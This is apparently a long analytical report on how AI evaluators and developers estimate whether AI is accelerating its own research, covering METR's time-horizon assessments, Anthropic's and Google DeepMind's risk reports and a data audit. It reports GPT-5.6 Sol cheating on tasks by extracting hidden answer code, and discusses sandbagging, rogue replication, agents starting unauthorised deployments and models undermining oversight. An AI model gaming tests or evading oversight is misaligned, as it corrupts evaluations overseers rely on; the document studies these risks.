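With an exponent of 0.5, Mythos Preview would already have met the threshold. With 0.4, a modest improvement in the next model would be enough. Nobody has measured the exponent inside an AI company, and it could change. For example, if AI became good at choosing which experiments to run, researchers would get more from the same chips. An estimate based on past research, when people chose the experiments, might then be too low. Whether Mythos Preview is judged to be far below the threshold or at it depends on how well such estimates apply to AI companies now.

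The reconstruction also shows why the index is too imprecise to detect modest changes in the pace of progress. If Opus 4.6 had already doubled productivity, then with an exponent of 0.19 it would have multiplied progress by 1.14, and the step up to Mythos Preview would have raised the pace by only another 14%. The method gives ratios anywhere from 1.86 to 4.3 for the same data, so it could not detect a change of that size.

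### How much staff estimates are worth

The fourfold figure is itself doubtful. It came from an informal poll on the company's messaging system, which 130 people chose to answer. They picked from a list of options, and the question included an example of a much smaller gain, which may have influenced some of them. Staff may also misjudge their own speed. In METR's trial, experienced programmers believed AI tools were helping them when the tools were slowing them down.

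People may also answer the question correctly and still give a misleading number. For example, an engineer might use AI to build a chart-making tool in one day instead of ten. That is a tenfold gain on the task, but the engineer would never have built the tool without AI, and it may be worth only half a day's ordinary work to the company. Anthropic has noted that employees often move to different kinds of work as models improve, which makes it hard to compare their work with what they would do without AI.

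These errors would mostly make the true gain smaller than four, which supports Anthropic's conclusion. With an exponent of 0.19, they make little difference, because a true gain of two would give a multiplier of 1.1 and a true gain of eight would give 1.5, both well below the threshold. With an exponent of 0.4, the same two gains would give 1.3 and 2.3, which are on opposite sides of it. A better survey would therefore settle the question only for someone who already had a value for the exponent.

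A company could learn more from an experiment than from a poll, because the result wouldn't depend on anyone's ability to imagine working without AI. The company could give some randomly chosen teams a new model a month before the others and compare what they produced. Teams share code and ideas, which would make the difference harder to measure, and a month is a short time for research.

In May 2026, METR reviewed the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, which included results from such surveys. The report covered Opus 4.6 and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research, in any field, was very low. METR found that the survey results provided little evidence about this risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one person's missing answer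 as a "no".

METR objected that the overall argument left out the possibility that AI might substantially accelerate research long before it could automate all of it. Anthropic's April assessment of Mythos Preview considers this possibility but calls it unlikely by default. It argues that so much talent and computing power already goes into improving AI that a narrow skill would have to be extraordinary to double the pace of progress.

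METR would probably have rejected the February conclusion if it had had to rely only on Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged in the three months after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a major field of research. Anthropic didn't have this evidence when it released the model, and it would be reckless to get it through three months of public use if the model were more dangerous.

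### Which trend is a new model "on"?

In the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic described the new model as on trend. This offers limited reassurance, because after a jump the model could be compared with any of several trends.

Anthropic later estimated that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above a line fitted to its earlier models, whose scores had been rising by 13.6 points a year. That put the model about five months ahead of that trend. Suppose its successor appeared two months later. If the jump was a measurement error, the successor should fall back on the old line, about 3.5 points below Mythos Preview's recorded score. If the jump was real but the old pace then resumed, the successor should score about 2.3 points more than Mythos Preview. If Anthropic's progress had sped up to 28.8 points a year, it should score 4.8 points more.

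An analyst who fits a new line that includes Mythos Preview could call the last of these results "on trend", but it would be the most worrying of the three because it would mean the faster pace had continued. In April, Anthropic said that it did not know whether the change of slope would last and that it would keep watching. The only way to find out is to compare each new model with the old line. If analysts refit the line after every jump, a company could double its pace in several steps without finding any single model unusual.

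Claude Opus 4.7, the first model to follow Mythos Preview, doesn't help show whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress. It came out nine days after Mythos Preview and was only 1.0 point above the old trend line, within the margin of error. It was less capable than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic must have finished most of the work on it before Mythos Preview could contribute much.

A fixed baseline can go out of date for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. If Anthropic tripled its spending on chips, every later model might beat the baseline. The company would then need to estimate how much of the gain the extra chips should have produced, and examine the rest. Outsiders can't do that calculation without published figures for computing power.

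### Google DeepMind's October report

Google DeepMind's framework has separate critical levels for AI that accelerates machine-learning research and AI that automates it, and the Gemini 4 Argon model card lists both as not reached, according to FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It also finds that some parts of the work are becoming automated, while humans remain involved.

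The words "end-to-end" are important because a company can completely automate one step of a process and hardly speed up the whole. If writing code takes 30% of a research project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project still takes 70% as long as before, a speed-up of only 1.4 times.

A Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), reports that AI wrote more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code. The share of code changes that employees handed over entirely to an AI agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, but a person still checked every change before release. People also remained essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why a training run had gone wrong. The assessment drew on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, fewer than Anthropic's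 18.

The 88% is less reassuring than it looks because it includes changes in which a person corrected only one line, as well as changes that a person largely designed. It is also falling, since the share that agents handled alone grew by more than half in five months. If that growth rate continued, agents would handle half of all changes alone by about the end of 2027. If the share instead rose by the same number of percentage points each month, it would reach half in 2030. Two measurements aren't enough to tell which projection is closer, but a company that published the figure twice a year could soon tell.

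Google DeepMind also has an internal index, built from 92 tests. It rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 points a month afterwards. The second rate is 1.3 times the first, well below Anthropic's range, and the difference is not statistically significant. But half a year includes only a few major models, so a significance test could easily miss a real speed-up of 30%, which is the size of the effect that Anthropic's figures imply for a fourfold productivity gain. The index gives good reason to doubt that Google DeepMind's pace had tripled, but it can't rule out that AI was already making a moderate difference.

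Argon was above the trend. Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and investment, whereas Anthropic had credited human research for its own model's result. Both explanations are plausible, but each comes from the company that developed the model in question. Google DeepMind's is easier to check in principle, because computing power can be measured. An auditor with access to the training records could estimate how much the extra computing power alone should have improved Argon.

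In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz points out that leading developers increasingly run many tests and then make an overall judgement. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture but fails completely in one that only wants to appear safe. He considers the decisions so far reasonable, but notes that no company is willing to commit in advance to what would change its mind.

### What Google's leaders said

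Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sounded more enthusiastic the week the report came out, saying that the company was starting to get onto the path of recursive self-improvement, with Gemini models helping to create their next version. Vihan Jain, a manager responsible for this work at Google DeepMind, wrote that Argon was built into its own evolution.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August, went further in a Financial Times interview at the end of November. He said that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the company's models, according to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026), and the faster pace of releases, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). He also said that Google would keep humans overseeing the process because of the danger of losing control.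 But unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes that he gave no figure for the size of the effect, and that his remarks do not mean Gemini can develop its successor by itself.

The report and Kavukcuoglu may both have been right. The report's figures run to September, and Google released more Gemini 4 models between then and the interview, including Neon on 18 November. AI may have contributed more to those models than to Argon. The two accounts also use different standards. AI could be one of several important causes of recent gains without producing a significant change in the index.

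I would not put much weight on the interview, though.

Kavukcuoglu was speaking for a company that competes with OpenAI and Anthropic and expects to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, so he had good reason to describe its progress as self-reinforcing. The company had the opposite incentive in its safety report, because finding that AI had accelerated research could oblige it to add safeguards. An index with a fixed baseline was published for Argon, and publishing one for Neon would provide better evidence than his statement or the report.

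Specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the research firm Gladstone AI in October that full recursive self-improvement would begin within 3 to 12 months. FutureSearch estimated a chance of about 31% that Google DeepMind would report crossing one of its machine-learning research levels by the end of 2027. These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because the second requires the company to announce the crossing, and a developer that always found another explanation for its above-trend models would never announce one.

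## Outside assessors: placing one developer's models on a public trend

Anthropic and Google DeepMind compared their new models with trends they had measured themselves. An outside assessor can run the same tests on models from every developer to find out where one company stands relative to the field. METR has done this for several of OpenAI's models. Its assessments combine a public trend with information from the company, and some conclusions depend on statements that METR could not check.

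### How METR measures a time horizon

For its November 2025 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR used 170 tasks, from very short software jobs to research problems in machine learning. METR had estimated how long each one takes a skilled person, mostly by timing contractors. The model attempted all the tasks, and METR fitted a logistic curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

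chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and k is how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%.

METR estimated h at 2 hours 42 minutes and the 80% horizon at about 30 minutes, which implies k is about 0.82. The curve gives the model a 36% chance of success on a task twice as long as its horizon and a 16% chance on a 20-hour task. METR also tested the model on two projects that would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. The model and an early version of it failed all ten attempts, which would happen about one time in six if each attempt had an independent 16% chance of success.

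Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. The second fault would cause only a limited error in a forecast. If those people took twice as long as typical professionals, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be unchanged. A forecast of when models will pass some fixed length would be too early by one doubling time. METR found a smaller error of this kind when removing seven faulty tasks raised the horizons of both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and its predecessor, GPT-5, by 28%.

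Unrealistic tasks are a more serious problem. A computer can score every task, and none involves working with or against other agents. If AI is improving faster at such tasks than at ordinary work, the trend itself will overstate progress at ordinary work.

### Projecting forward from GPT-5

METR assessed GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in August 2025, and measured a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. It was concerned that AI could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. It was also concerned about "rogue replication", in which AI systems obtain the resources to run independently of people and prevent anyone from shutting them down. METR concluded that further incremental development of GPT-5 was unlikely to lead to either.

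METR used "incremental" to mean an improvement no larger than the step from OpenAI's earlier o3 model to GPT-5. This made its conclusion, that the next models would be safe if they were not much better, partly circular. METR recognised the problem, and in its November assessment it looked six months ahead instead.

The simplest projection uses the formula

horizon after T months = present horizon × 2^(T / doubling time)

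GPT-5 has a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. If horizons grow from there at METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, they would reach about 4.1 hours in six months and 20 hours in about 22 months. At the more recent doubling time of four months, they would reach about 6.5 hours in six months and 20 hours in about 12 and a half.

METR deliberately made its own projection from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max pessimistic. It resampled its data many times, each time drawing a plausible current time horizon and a plausible growth rate for OpenAI's models. It also assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in-house 60 days before release. Only 2.5% of the projections for April 2026 were above 13 hours 25 minutes. METR believed that most other reasonable extrapolations would stay below 20 hours, so it used 20 hours as its upper bound.

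METR then judged that a model with a 20-hour horizon would still not be capable enough for either danger, so its level of concern was somewhere above 20 hours. One reason was that people have to check what AI writes. If checking a piece of code takes 15% as long as writing it, AI cannot make that work more than 6.7 times as fast, and METR thought checking would take more than 10% as long as writing in at least some areas. It also noted that agents that could solve hour-long programming tasks made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

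The best models improved faster than either simple projection. In February 2026, six months after GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. Part of the difference came from a changed starting point. According to Lee, METR's chart by then put GPT-5 at about 3 hours. Starting from 3 hours, the two projections are 5.4 and 8.5 hours, which are still below 12 but within the interval of 5 to 66 hours. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours in the spring. That was above METR's pessimistic projection for April but below its upper bound.

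However, METR had made that projection for OpenAI, and Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are Anthropic's. In June 2026, METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours using its standard method. Growth from 3 hours to 11.3 in ten and a half months is one doubling every five and a half months, which is between METR's two rates. The forecast was reasonable for OpenAI but would have been wrong as a limit on the whole field.

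Another problem with extending the trend is that the same proportional increase in the time horizon may be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

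On METR's chart, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023 and its o1 had one of 40 minutes in December 2024. The record then rose from 40 minutes to 12 hours in the next 14 months. This recent growth is more impressive because most of the earlier tenfold increase was in the range where longer tasks are barely harder, so progress might have slowed after it.

### What METR took on trust

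METR measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max itself, but its conclusion about risk also relied on answers from OpenAI. METR said that it had not independently verified these answers and assumed for its assessment that they were true. It had introduced a checklist of such assurances for GPT-5. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR said that OpenAI's answers had made it more confident that the test results were not misleading.

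| What METR concluded | What OpenAI told METR |
|---|---|
| The measured horizon was not a serious underestimate | OpenAI had not suppressed the relevant abilities, and had shared any technique known to improve results drastically |
| The model's written reasoning was useful evidence about whether it was deliberately underperforming | Training had not directly pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
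| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to interfere with safety work or evidence | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety or testing work, and kept some human oversight of security work |
| Twenty hours was a reasonable upper bound for the next six months | Confidential information about METR's assumptions |

A false answer to the first point could have changed the conclusion. If OpenAI had withheld a technique that tripled the model's horizon to 8.1 hours, a four-month doubling time would have brought the horizon to 23 hours within six months, above METR's upper bound. A seven-month doubling time would have brought it to about 15 hours over the same period.

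METR had some evidence of its own on most of these points. It tried other software for running the model, which seemed to work less well than METR's software. It also searched 81 records of the model's reasoning and found no sign of deliberate underperformance. But as an outsider, METR could not search for techniques it had never heard of, and only OpenAI knew its plans for the next six months. METR explicitly excluded an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power from its finding of low risk, and these are the developments most likely to make a forecast based on past trends fail.

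OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's text before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential material and said it had not changed any conclusions as a result. But it advised readers not to treat the assessment as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information.

### When the tasks became too easy

Early signs suggested that METR's task set would not stay useful for long. In November 2025, METR calculated the time horizon of an imaginary agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task. That horizon was about 10 hours, or a little over 15.5 hours without the faulty tasks. Real models reached that range within months.

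At that level, the result depends on a few long tasks, so a few doubtful successes can change it greatly. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's horizon in three ways.

| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
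| As failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting cheating as success raised the estimate about 24-fold for Sol, whereas for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it had raised it only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. METR did not consider any of Sol's three figures a robust measurement.

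METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The trend is a reasonable prior, since most new models have been close to it. But an assessor who uses the trend to judge how capable a model is can't also use that model to check whether the trend has broken. The only new evidence on that question was the benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

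METR has since broadened its methods to include the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spent about $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models could spend up to $10,000 per attempt, and the best achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 would have produced a gain of about 4%. The measure has no fixed ceiling, but the human cost is very uncertain and the contest covers only one kind of research.

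*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's results from an expanded set of tests. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Judging such work takes people's time and leaves more room for disagreement than automatic scoring, but these tasks test abilities closer to those a model would need to take over research.

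### Epoch AI's check of Anthropic's hacking claims

Outside assessors can also use a public trend to test a developer's claim about one ability. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Some sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence on finding flaws separately from the evidence on exploiting them.

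To measure how well models exploit flaws, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a cyber version of its capability index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Both models were above the trend, but their intervals overlap, so the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain.

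Epoch AI also found out why the sceptics had seen little difference. Some of their scores came from an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger. Several of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, and the gap appeared on newer, harder tests. Anyone placing a model on a trend therefore has to check which version the scores came from and whether the tests were hard enough.

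The evidence about finding software flaws was less clear because no suitable unsaturated benchmark existed. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also providing up to $100 million in credits to help partners search their software, so some of the increase may have come from more searching. If organisations searched three times as hard and found 3.6 times as many flaws, for example, they found only 1.2 times as many per unit of effort. Epoch AI did not have the spending figures to calculate this.

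The maintainers of curl, a widely used and unusually well-tested piece of software, had already checked it for flaws with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one more, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. This is a single case, but it fits Epoch AI's view that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's main advantages in this work were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. Both could save security staff a lot of time.

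### The pilot with four developers

Tests of a finished model show little about how a company uses AI internally. They also cannot establish whether a model that misbehaves less has better intentions or has learned to avoid detection. METR said in its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that answering this would require deep access to a developer's internal systems.

METR had tried a broader approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot covering 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. The companies also provided non-public information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast their capabilities were advancing. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company which non-public information could be published, and then published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March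 2026)* (2026).

METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) draws on much more than a time horizon. It lists six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, information from the companies and public reports of how AI performs in practice. When progress was easy to check, agents could complete some software projects that would take people days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement. Completing some projects of that length is a weaker achievement than a 50% time horizon of days or weeks, which would require success on about half of all such tasks.

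METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small deployments without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

The companies could not veto the public report, which gave METR more independence than it had when assessing OpenAI's models. But they could redact information about themselves, and METR mentioned redactions only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. Until a company had approved the use of its non-public information, it could also leave the pilot without METR telling anyone.

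The option to leave silently may have made companies more willing to take part, but it also makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose one company in five has alarming evidence and half of those withdraw. Only one in nine of the remaining companies then has alarming evidence, and readers do not know that anyone left. METR also acknowledged that it needed good relations with the companies. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly supported nor important to its conclusions, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

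The pilot combined evidence about four developers into a general finding about all of them. Each company could compare its private report with the public one, but outsiders learned little about which companies were ahead or behind.

### METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic

METR later reviewed an argument from one company, Anthropic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the risk that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, could cause a catastrophe by misusing its access to important systems. Anthropic rated this risk "low". Its previous rating was "very low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

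In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low for Anthropic's models as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found Anthropic's report inadequate for ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

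These positions are compatible. Suppose someone starts with a 20% probability that the risk is higher than Anthropic believes. Using its methods, Anthropic would conclude that the risk is low 95% of the time if it were low, and 70% of the time if it were higher. A finding of "low" would then reduce the person's probability only from 20% to about 16%. If the methods missed a higher risk only 10% of the time, the same finding would reduce it to under 3%. When the methods are weak, most of the reassurance has to come from other evidence, in this case the limits of what the models could do at the time.

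METR's agreement about July's models does not automatically extend to their successors. The review appeared about three months after the July date it covered. In that time, the field's time horizons would have grown by roughly 35% if they doubled every seven months, or roughly 75% if they doubled every four.

METR had seen Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, which contained examples missing from the public one. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR still agreed that the risk was low, but the examples gave it another reason to base that judgement on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the monitoring. Someone who read only the public version could agree with the rating but trust the monitoring too much.

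Anthropic's own case for a low rating was broader. The company argued that its models were unlikely to be good at secretly undermining oversight, that severe and widespread misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that it would probably stop most attempts at harm. It also acknowledged that models might hide their behaviour better or recognise tests more often than it believed, or might change suddenly as they grew.

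The terms of the October review limited what METR could add. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, whereas its March 2026 review of an earlier report on sabotage also drew on its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review, but METR stated that Anthropic made no redactions and that METR's conclusions did not change while the company reviewed the text.

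METR had much more access for its separate November assessment of automated research, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether the missing material mattered to the findings. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

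Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the company's redactions to METR's related study of how fast Anthropic was progressing. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him explaining that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He accepted that withholding them made METR's work harder to check. His argument is strongest for research methods that a competitor could copy, and weaker for evidence about how well a safeguard works, which outsiders need to judge a risk rating. However, publishing some of that evidence could help people evade the safeguard.

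## What carries over from general evidence to one developer

Companies, regulators and outside assessors have combined general and developer-specific evidence in very different ways. The table compares the main cases. In the nuclear case, the specific evidence is about one plant instead of one developer.

| Case | General evidence | Specific evidence | Rule for joining them | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
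| Nuclear failure rates | Industry records | One plant's failures and years of operation | Explicit: Bayes' rule | Possible as the plant's record grows |
| EU Code of Practice | Incidents, panels, trend forecasts | Model tests, usage data | Judgement: each developer chooses | Past accuracy should affect the safety margin |
| Virology test and epidemic risk | Panel's conditional forecast | Score of OpenAI's o3 | Explicit: 0.3% becomes 1.5% | Score known, risk in 2028 not yet |
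| SaferAI's cyberattack models | Crime statistics, expert estimates | Benchmark scores | Explicit: simulation | Not against real attacks |
| Mythos 5 and biological weapons | Usual lag between tests and practice | Tests, planning exercise | Judgement | Not in a laboratory |
| Anthropic's research speed | Public benchmark data | Capability index, interviews, surveys | Judgement | Partly, by later models |
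| Google DeepMind's research speed | Little: mainly its own trend | Capability index, survey, code records | Judgement | Not yet |
| METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Growth in time horizons | Measured horizon, OpenAI's answers | Explicit projection, then judgement | OpenAI stayed below the limit on METR's standard measure |
| Epoch AI on Mythos Preview's hacking | Trend in cyber benchmarks | Mythos Preview's scores | Explicit: months ahead of trend | Was itself a check on Anthropic |

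An explicit rule can still have guesses as its inputs. The 1.5% in the virology case came from experts imagining a situation they thought was years away, and SaferAI's simulation multiplies many expert estimates together. Only the nuclear method can use counted events on both sides. METR calculated its projection but relied on judgement when it decided that a model with a 20-hour horizon would not be dangerous.

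Later events have tested several claims about what AI models can do. They have not yet tested any of the estimates of harm.

### The three steps of transfer

Using a field-wide trend to estimate the risk from one developer requires three inferences, any of which can be wrong on its own: from public measurements to the developer's unreleased models, from the average developer to this one, and from test results to harm in the world.

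A developer's best model may never appear on a public chart. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has an internal model, Model 2, that appears to be more powerful than Mythos and that the company does not plan to release. The size of its lead depends on the measure. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* puts the lead at only about 1.5 points on Anthropic's capability index, or about six weeks of progress at the company's pace before Mythos Preview. But on a test of whether models could replace Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, well above Mythos Preview's 54.8% and Mythos 5's 50.3%.

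Anthropic's CoBench test gives a model the company's code, logs and internal messages as they stood on a past date. The model has to find the cause of a problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved. In its September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Model 2 had closed about a quarter of the gap between Mythos Preview's score and 85%, which nobody could have learned by testing released models.

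METR tried to allow for hidden models by assuming that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days before release. That only works if a developer eventually releases its best model.

A company can be ahead of the field, improve faster than the field, or both. Anthropic's recent models show why the difference matters. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the company's old trend line in April. Mythos 5 scored 159.5 in June and Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0 in September, a rise of 2.5 points in about three months. The rise would have been 3.4 points at the old pace of 13.6 points a year, and 7.2 points at the faster pace of 28.8 points a year.

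Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had moved the whole trend line up once without making it steeper. If so, the old pace still applies to Anthropic, but a forecaster who also kept the old level would place the company about five months behind where it is. The scores fit this explanation best, but each has a 95% interval 9 to 11 points wide, and they cover only released models. By November, Mowshowitz was arguing that a steady pace with a single jump was untenable given the unreleased models.

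**From a test to harm.** The 2025 models matched expert virologists on a written test but gave novices little measurable help in finishing laboratory work. Anthropic is increasingly concerned about a similar gap in its own test of whether a model can design DNA that evades screening. The results may be a poor guide to whether the designs would work biologically, because the automatic grading may pass a design that would fail in a laboratory and reject one that would succeed.

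In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind bases its estimates of harm on published research, case studies, expert surveys and the judgement of its own staff. The company calls these estimates highly uncertain and uses them mainly to decide which scenarios deserve attention first. This use is easier to defend than quoting the estimates as probabilities.

Errors build up across the steps. Suppose an analyst ends with a 2% risk, and each of the three steps could be off by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are independent, the combined factor is about 2^√3, or 3.3, so a reasonable range is 0.6% to 6.6%. If one mistake pushes all three steps the same way, the factor is eight and the range is 0.25% to 16%.

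### An audit of the public record

The chain starts with public evidence. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones but found that the data could not support the analysis without strong extra assumptions. He audited the data instead, using public records up to 12 August 2026.

The audit covers 62 AI systems, of which 27 are closed (their developers keep the trained model to themselves) and 35 are open-weight (anyone can download the trained model). A common way to forecast AI progress is to relate computing power to ability, which requires measures of both for the same systems. Only seven systems had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon.

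| | Both | Time horizon only | Compute only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed systems | 7 | 19 | 1 |
| Open-weight systems | 0 | 0 | 35 |

The compute estimates are not missing at random, since the 19 closed systems without one include every closed system in the sample from 2026. An analyst who fits a line to the other seven relies on older models from companies that disclosed more, and must assume that newer models from developers that disclose less follow the same pattern. The line also cannot separate the effect of computing power from that of better algorithms or data. For a company that publishes open-weight models, the sample contains no time horizons of comparable systems.

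Gaps in public records matter less to a developer studying itself, because it knows how much computing power it used. Costa notes that private records may be much denser than public ones. A developer could therefore fit a curve to data on its own models, but outsiders could not check that curve.

**Changing the test can change the trend.** METR has replaced version 1.0 of its time-horizon measurements with version 1.1. If the new version had raised every model's horizon by the same percentage, the doubling time would have stayed the same. To check, Costa took seven systems that METR had measured with both versions and fitted

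log₂(new horizon) = α + β × log₂(old horizon)

If β were 1, one doubling on the old version would equal one doubling on the new. β was estimated at 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), so one doubling on the old version is about 1.2 doublings on the new. The same rate of model improvement that gives a doubling time of seven months on the old version therefore gives 5.8 months on the new (95% interval 5.0 to 6.9). A developer two doublings away from a threshold would have 11.6 months to prepare instead of 14.

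Mixing the versions creates a different error. If both versions give the same one-hour horizon for one model, a model with a four-hour horizon on the old version would have a horizon of about 5.3 hours on the new one. An analyst who used old scores for early models and new scores for later ones would see a false gain of about a third at the changeover.

Seven systems are too few to measure the slope well. Leaving out one system at a time gave slopes between 1.126 and 1.275, and Costa estimates that detecting a 10% change reliably would take about 31 systems. He also treats the old scores as exact, but random errors in them would usually make the slope look smaller than it is.

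The choice of scale can matter even more. He compared six systems on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.976 with the percentages converted to log odds and 1.984 with their plain logarithms.

**Most of the numbers come from METR**, which supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative events in the audit (73%). Using a standard measure of concentration, Costa calculates that the record is as diverse as one with 1.85 equally large sources. He does not blame METR, whose openness about its methods made the audit possible. But a flaw in METR's tasks would affect most of the record, and few other long-running programmes could reveal it. Even Fithian's critical reanalysis of time horizons uses METR's data.

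METR's 73% share appears to count each of its systems twice. The audit has METR horizons at both 50% and 80% success for 26 systems, which would account for all 52 events. Counting each system once would reduce the share to 26 of 45, or 58%. The sample was also selected, partly for having the records that the original forecast needed, so its percentages do not describe AI systems in general. The paper has one author, who chose what to include. Selection is less likely to explain the shortage of systems with both measurements, because a sample chosen to support that comparison still contained only seven.

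### Counting the same evidence twice

Forecasters have often seen evidence from one developer before anyone formally combines it with their forecast. Suppose a panel gives a 20% probability that a developer will cross a threshold within a year. The developer then updates that forecast with its latest test result, which is three times as likely if the developer will cross the threshold as if it won't. This raises the odds from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%.

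But suppose the panel already knew the result. Before seeing it, the panel would have said about 8%, or odds of 1 to 12. Multiplying those odds by three gives 3 to 12, or 20%. The panel's 20% was therefore already correct, and the second update counted the same result twice, raising the estimate to about 43%.

The error is harder to spot if only some panelists had seen the result. If the half who had seen it said 20% and the other half said 7.7%, the average would be 13.8%. Tripling the odds gives 32.5%, which is still much too high. Correcting the error requires knowing which panelists had seen it.

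Dating each forecast helps, as long as the forecasters also list the main evidence they used. In the survey for 2025, analysts could separate the FrontierMath forecasts made before OpenAI announced o3's score from those made after. Dates are less useful when news of a result has spread privately, so a developer can also collect forecasts before showing anyone the result. This gives the developer the pre-result forecast, the 8%, directly. Comparing it with the same people's later forecasts shows how much weight they gave the test.

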